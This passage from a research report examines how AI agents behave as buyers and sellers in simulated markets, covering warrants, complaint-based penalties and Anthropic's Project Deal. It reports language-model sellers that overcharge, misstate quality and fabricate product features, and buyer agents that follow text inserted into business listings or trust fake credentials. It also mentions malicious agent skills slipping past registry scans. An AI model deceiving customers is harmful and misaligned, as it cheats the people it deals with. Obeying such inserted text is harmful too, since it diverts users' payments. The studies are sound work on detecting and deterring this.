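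Both accuracy studies used data from before Tencent's scanner joined, so they do not show how well the current checks work. Adding scanners does not guarantee that they will catch every malicious skill. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that a malicious copy of a popular skill was still on a different registry, skills.sh, after passing three scans.

Limits on what skills can do after installation can help protect users from bad skills that a registry misses. OpenClaw has introduced a mode that checks an agent's commands against a set of rules before running them, and refers some to a person. A malicious skill that passed the scans would still have to get its commands past those rules. Unlike the limits on trading algorithms, this protection works only if users turn it on.

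## Experiments with AI agents as buyers and sellers

Silverfort's test on ClawHub showed one AI agent choosing one skill. Other researchers have simulated whole markets in which language models are the sellers, the buyers or both. These researchers know the true quality of every item, so they can count lies directly. They can also change one rule while keeping the rest the same. This lets them test whether agents respond to reputation as people do, both as buyers and as sellers.

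All the models in these experiments were more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may behave differently, as successive Claude models did in Gray Swan's tests.

### Expert services with people and with GPT-5.1

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) compare AI agents with people most directly. They copied the design of a 2011 experiment with human players and had GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, play both experts and customers. The market resembles car repair, where customers don't know what work they need.

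Four experts and four customers trade for 16 rounds. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who pays whether or not the treatment works. A customer who stays away earns 1.6.

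Suppose a customer has a big problem and an expert charges 7 for the expensive treatment. If the expert treats the problem honestly, it earns 1 and the customer gains 3. If it undertreats and overcharges the customer by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one, it earns 5 and the customer loses 7.

In half of the markets, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds. In the other half, the experts' labels changed every round. The table shows how often experts undertreated.

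| Experts | Customers could not recognise them | Customers could recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise both sides' total payoff | 6% | 3% |

When customers could recognise them, people also overcharged less often, 62% of the time instead of 79%. GPT-5.1 with no stated goal overcharged more often, 100% of the time instead of 62%. A single sentence about fairness reduced undertreatment far more than reputation did.

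The customer agents are a large part of the reason. They mostly looked at prices, and once prices were low enough they kept hiring experts that cheated them. When the experts were maximising their own payoff, the four customers earned a combined $55 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise the experts and $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying away. But when the experts had no stated goal, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

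Each customer knew only its own past dealings and could not learn from the other three customers' bad experiences, so the experiment did not test a public score like eBay's. The players also knew that round 16 was the last. A purely selfish expert has no reason to be honest in that round, so customers have no reason to trust it then, whatever it did in round 15. The expert therefore has no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-5.1's cheating may therefore reflect the rules of the game more than any failure to understand reputation, although people under the same rules were more honest than this reasoning predicts.

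Making experts liable worked more reliably. In single-round markets where experts could choose both the treatment and the bill, customers hired only experts that were maximising the total payoff. When the bill had to match the treatment, customers also hired experts with no stated goal, but those experts still cheated. When a liability rule forced experts to solve the problem, every customer took part, whatever the experts' goal. But the simulation enforced this rule perfectly, whereas in a real market somebody would have to discover that the problem remained unsolved.

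### Warrants: staking money on a claim

A truth warrant is a stake that a seller puts up in advance on one claim and forfeits if the claim is false. It can compensate a cheated buyer, as eBay's buyer guarantee does, but the money comes from the seller's stake.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was several generations old by late 2026. Each seller chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the claim, the price and the seller's counts of good and bad ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. The market set the prices. A seller's profit on each sale was

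profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − δ × stake,

where δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a warranted claim and 0 otherwise.

A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The stake on a claim of high quality is $8, and a challenge costs the buyer $1.

| Item advertised as high quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
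|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 8 − 4 = $4 | 12 − 8 = $4 |
| Claim is false, no warrant | 8 − 2 = $6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
| Claim is false, buyer challenges the warrant | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of false warranted claims, a seller earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per lie. That is less than the $4 from an honest sale if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies.

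Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times. These are the averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Most of the buyers' extra $709 came from an increase in the supply of genuine high-quality items, from 216 to 365. About $127 came from the drop in false claims.

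The comparison of warrants with ratings is less impressive because ratings could not affect sales in this market. Buyers had so much money that every listed item sold, whatever the seller's record. A seller with a budget of $18 a round could earn $54 by passing off nine low-quality items as high-quality, or $16 by selling four high-quality ones honestly. A seller that cared only about profit would have lied about every item, but GPT-4o lied about 13% of the items it sold. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ratings that can reduce a seller's sales.

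It is also unclear why warrants worked. Sellers could lie without attaching a warrant and still sell the item. The reported profits are exactly what sellers would have earned if none had forfeited a stake. Either the sellers who still lied attached no warrants, buyers did not challenge their claims, or the reported profits exclude penalties. If sellers paid few or no penalties, GPT-4o may have been reacting to the description of the penalty in its prompt.

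In separate runs with ratings only, Lei and colleagues asked sellers each round how they would act where ratings are weak. Every seller said it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last, much as the human sellers in Bolton and colleagues' laboratory did. About 63% of answers favoured resetting an identity to erase bad reviews, but the question described every seller as having a fraudulent past, whether or not it had one. The sellers' behaviour is better evidence. They used the market's reset option in about 11 of the 100 decisions in each run, even though bad ratings were not reducing their sales.

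Lei and colleagues then posted messages about financial trouble in a channel all the sellers could read. The table shows the average number of false sales per run.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0 |
| Rivals have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due in seven days | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Buyers gained more with warrants in all three cases. The difference in false sales after the message about price cuts is too small to mean much, given how widely the five runs varied. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition reduces profits, but the messages did not change any seller's actual prices or costs. The results also do not show that pressure makes agents lie more. Sellers in the ratings-only market made fewer false sales under pressure than the 46 they made without it, probably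 because they could talk to one another in the pressure runs and apparently could not in the others.

The result on warrants agrees with an earlier experiment that had human buyers. For *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025), Mehta, Nichols and colleagues recruited 250 people for about 5,000 rounds of sales. The AI sellers used deceptive advertising when ratings were the only check on them, and staked claims reduced this deception. The two studies are not independent, since Mehta also worked on TruthMarketTwin, which uses the same warrant design. A companion paper by the same team, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), estimates that warrants increased sales almost twice as much as reputation signals did. In that study, products with warrants also made their first sale much sooner, which would help honest newcomers.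 The higher sales show that buyers trusted the warrants, but they don't measure whether fewer buyers were cheated.

Like other stakes, warrants deter only the lies that buyers notice. In TruthMarketTwin, buyers learned the true quality immediately and the market judged every challenge correctly. If buyers noticed and challenged only one lie in ten, a warranted lie would earn an average of $5.20, more than an honest sale. At that rate, the stake on an $8 item would have to exceed $20 before honest sales earned more.

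### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace that can't check sellers' claims may still receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty that uses only these complaints. They tested it on four models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Each seller agent wrote listings for products from real catalogues. It saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true features, and could add other features to the listing. Yang and colleagues measured fabrication as the share of added features that the product's full record did not support. Even when sellers were instructed to list only genuine features, the fabrication rate under competition was between 63% and 80%.

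Those rates depend on prompts that gave the seller conflicting instructions. One version told the seller that its only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another warned that leaving out any feature a top rival listed would lose the sale, and added, "Ignore generic disclaimers." The experiment shows that models can follow a competing instruction over an instruction to be honest, which matters because real owners may well give both. It does not show how often the models would fabricate without pressure to compete. In the version about beating competitors, a warning that false claims lead to complaints and penalties cut fabrication to 43% for Gemini and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but left it at 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma.

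In the penalty scheme, each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. Reputation recovers slowly by itself and falls after each round by

penalty = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate and c sets the overall strength. The other two numbers deal with separate problems.

The threshold τ protects honest sellers from the complaints that some satisfied buyers make by mistake. The marketplace estimates the rate of these mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints and sets τ somewhat above it. This works only while enough sellers are close to honest.

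The slope λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints. With c = 1, λ = 3.6 and τ = 0.075, the penalty for a complaint rate of 0.15 is about 0.13, or two-thirds of a star, for a seller with a reputation of 0.2, and about 0.32, or 1.6 stars, for a seller with a reputation of 0.9. A complaint rate of 0.07 is below the threshold, so it brings no penalty.

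With λ set to 3.6, misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Yang and colleagues chose this value of λ without measuring it. Hui, Klein and Stahl found that eBay buyers grew harsher after a seller's first bad rating, which fits the direction of the assumption, but the change was much smaller.

In simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty. They kept 91% under a flat penalty with no threshold and 96% under the beta score, because both systems counted mistaken complaints against them. The first penalty also protected buyers from sellers that kept lying, since sellers with low reputations made fewer sales.

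Changing the sellers' behaviour was harder. The penalty alone had little effect, and fabrication fell only when Yang and colleagues added a reflection step, a short note in the seller's prompt after any round in which its reputation had dropped. In the note, they attributed the drop to whatever the seller had last changed in its listing and instructed it to reverse that change, without mentioning honesty. As a control, they gave other sellers a neutral note of the same length at the same points, asking them to review how they had approached the task. These sellers fabricated about as much with the penalty as without it.

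The reflection note worked best when it stayed in the prompt permanently after a seller's reputation first dropped. Fabrication then fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, to 16% and 20%, and by 17 and 34 points for the two models that had fabricated less. When the note appeared after a drop but did not stay, sellers started fabricating again as soon as their reputations recovered.

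Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because sellers that lost nothing by lying went on lying. But the note also contained a direct order to undo the last change. No group of sellers received that order without the penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lost sales from the effect of the order. The note would also be hard to use in practice, because a marketplace does not control sellers' prompts, and an owner who profits from fabrication has no reason to include it.

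Sellers might also try to exploit the threshold by keeping their lying just below it. When Yang and colleagues told agents to do this, the agents misjudged how much they could lie, fabricated 47% to 77% of their added features and lost their reputations. A seller that judged the limit better could get away with a small amount of lying. The scheme fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, as would happen with clients that, like the planner, cannot tell they have received bad work.

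### How buyer agents choose

In Erlei and Meub's study, customers paid too little attention to sellers' records. Experiments on buyer agents show two further weaknesses, as the agents trust what sellers say about themselves and accept the first offer.

*Magentic Marketplace*, an October 2025 Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, simulated markets for restaurant orders and building work. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers. In the tests of manipulation, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as that a restaurant was listed in the Michelin Guide or had 50,000 satisfied customers. Others inserted text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent.

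| Buyer agent's model | Fake credentials and popularity claims | Inserted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resisted | Mostly resisted |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mostly resisted | Some effect from the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | Paid the manipulators more | Often sent them every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Paid the manipulators more, and were especially easy to fool | Often sent them every payment |

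Newer and larger models were generally better at resisting fake credentials, so these may be less of a problem for the models of late 2026. GPT-4o did poorly, which is another reason not to generalise from TruthMarketTwin, where it played every buyer. Buyers also need to recognise genuine credentials, but Bansal and colleagues did not test whether agents could tell them from fake ones. An agent that ignored every credential, including genuine safety certificates, would score perfectly on their test.

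All the models had a strong bias towards the first offer they received, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests. The least biased result was from GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Unless competing offers are identical, a buyer agent that takes the first one may miss a better one, and a better record doesn't help a seller that answers second. Sellers that check their work before replying would lose business to faster ones, as Tomašev and colleagues feared. A marketplace could remove the advantage of answering first by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order.

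Longer lists of search results did not help buyers either. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. In such a market, the ranking of search results may affect buyers more than the ratings do, as with Silverfort's skill on ClawHub.

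Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they showed buyer agents an honest listing and a copy with invented features. When the copy had one invented feature, Gemma chose it 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini chose it at least 95% of the time. These buyers had no ratings and no way to check the claims, so preferring the longer list was reasonable. The test therefore shows how much lying helps sellers under those conditions, but not whether buyers would distrust a seller with a bad record.

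### Real goods and real owners

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in a market on the company's Slack. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then exchanged the goods. The experiment did not test reputation, because the market had no ratings and colleagues who would meet in person had little reason to cheat. It does show that owners can be poor judges of what their agents achieve.

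Anthropic ran the market four times and in two runs randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Ratings based on owners' satisfaction with their agents would not have shown the difference.

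The simulated markets were also very short. A seller in TruthMarketTwin made about 36 sales in a ratings-only run, while eBay sellers in Cabral and Hortaçsu's study averaged 241 sales before their first negative rating. The simulations can show how agents behave when they know the market will end soon, but not much about how they would treat a record built over thousands of deals.

A simulated seller also has no real business or reputation to lose. Its profit is only a number in its prompt, whereas the students in Bolton and colleagues' laboratory traded for real money. In a real market, a bad record costs the agent's owner money, and the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace its model. Reputation could therefore improve conduct even if the agent did not respond to it. These simulations don't test this effect, because the researchers fixed each agent's model and instructions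 for the whole run.

Erlei and Meub's figures give a rough idea of what an owner looking only at profit would choose. When customers could recognise experts but not check which treatment they had received, experts with no stated goal earned $2.17 a round and those told to care about fairness earned 93 cents, so the owner would leave the fairness instruction out. When customers could also verify the treatment, so that experts could no longer bill for work they hadn't done, those told to care about fairness earned more, at $1.15 a round compared with 87 cents for those with no stated goal.
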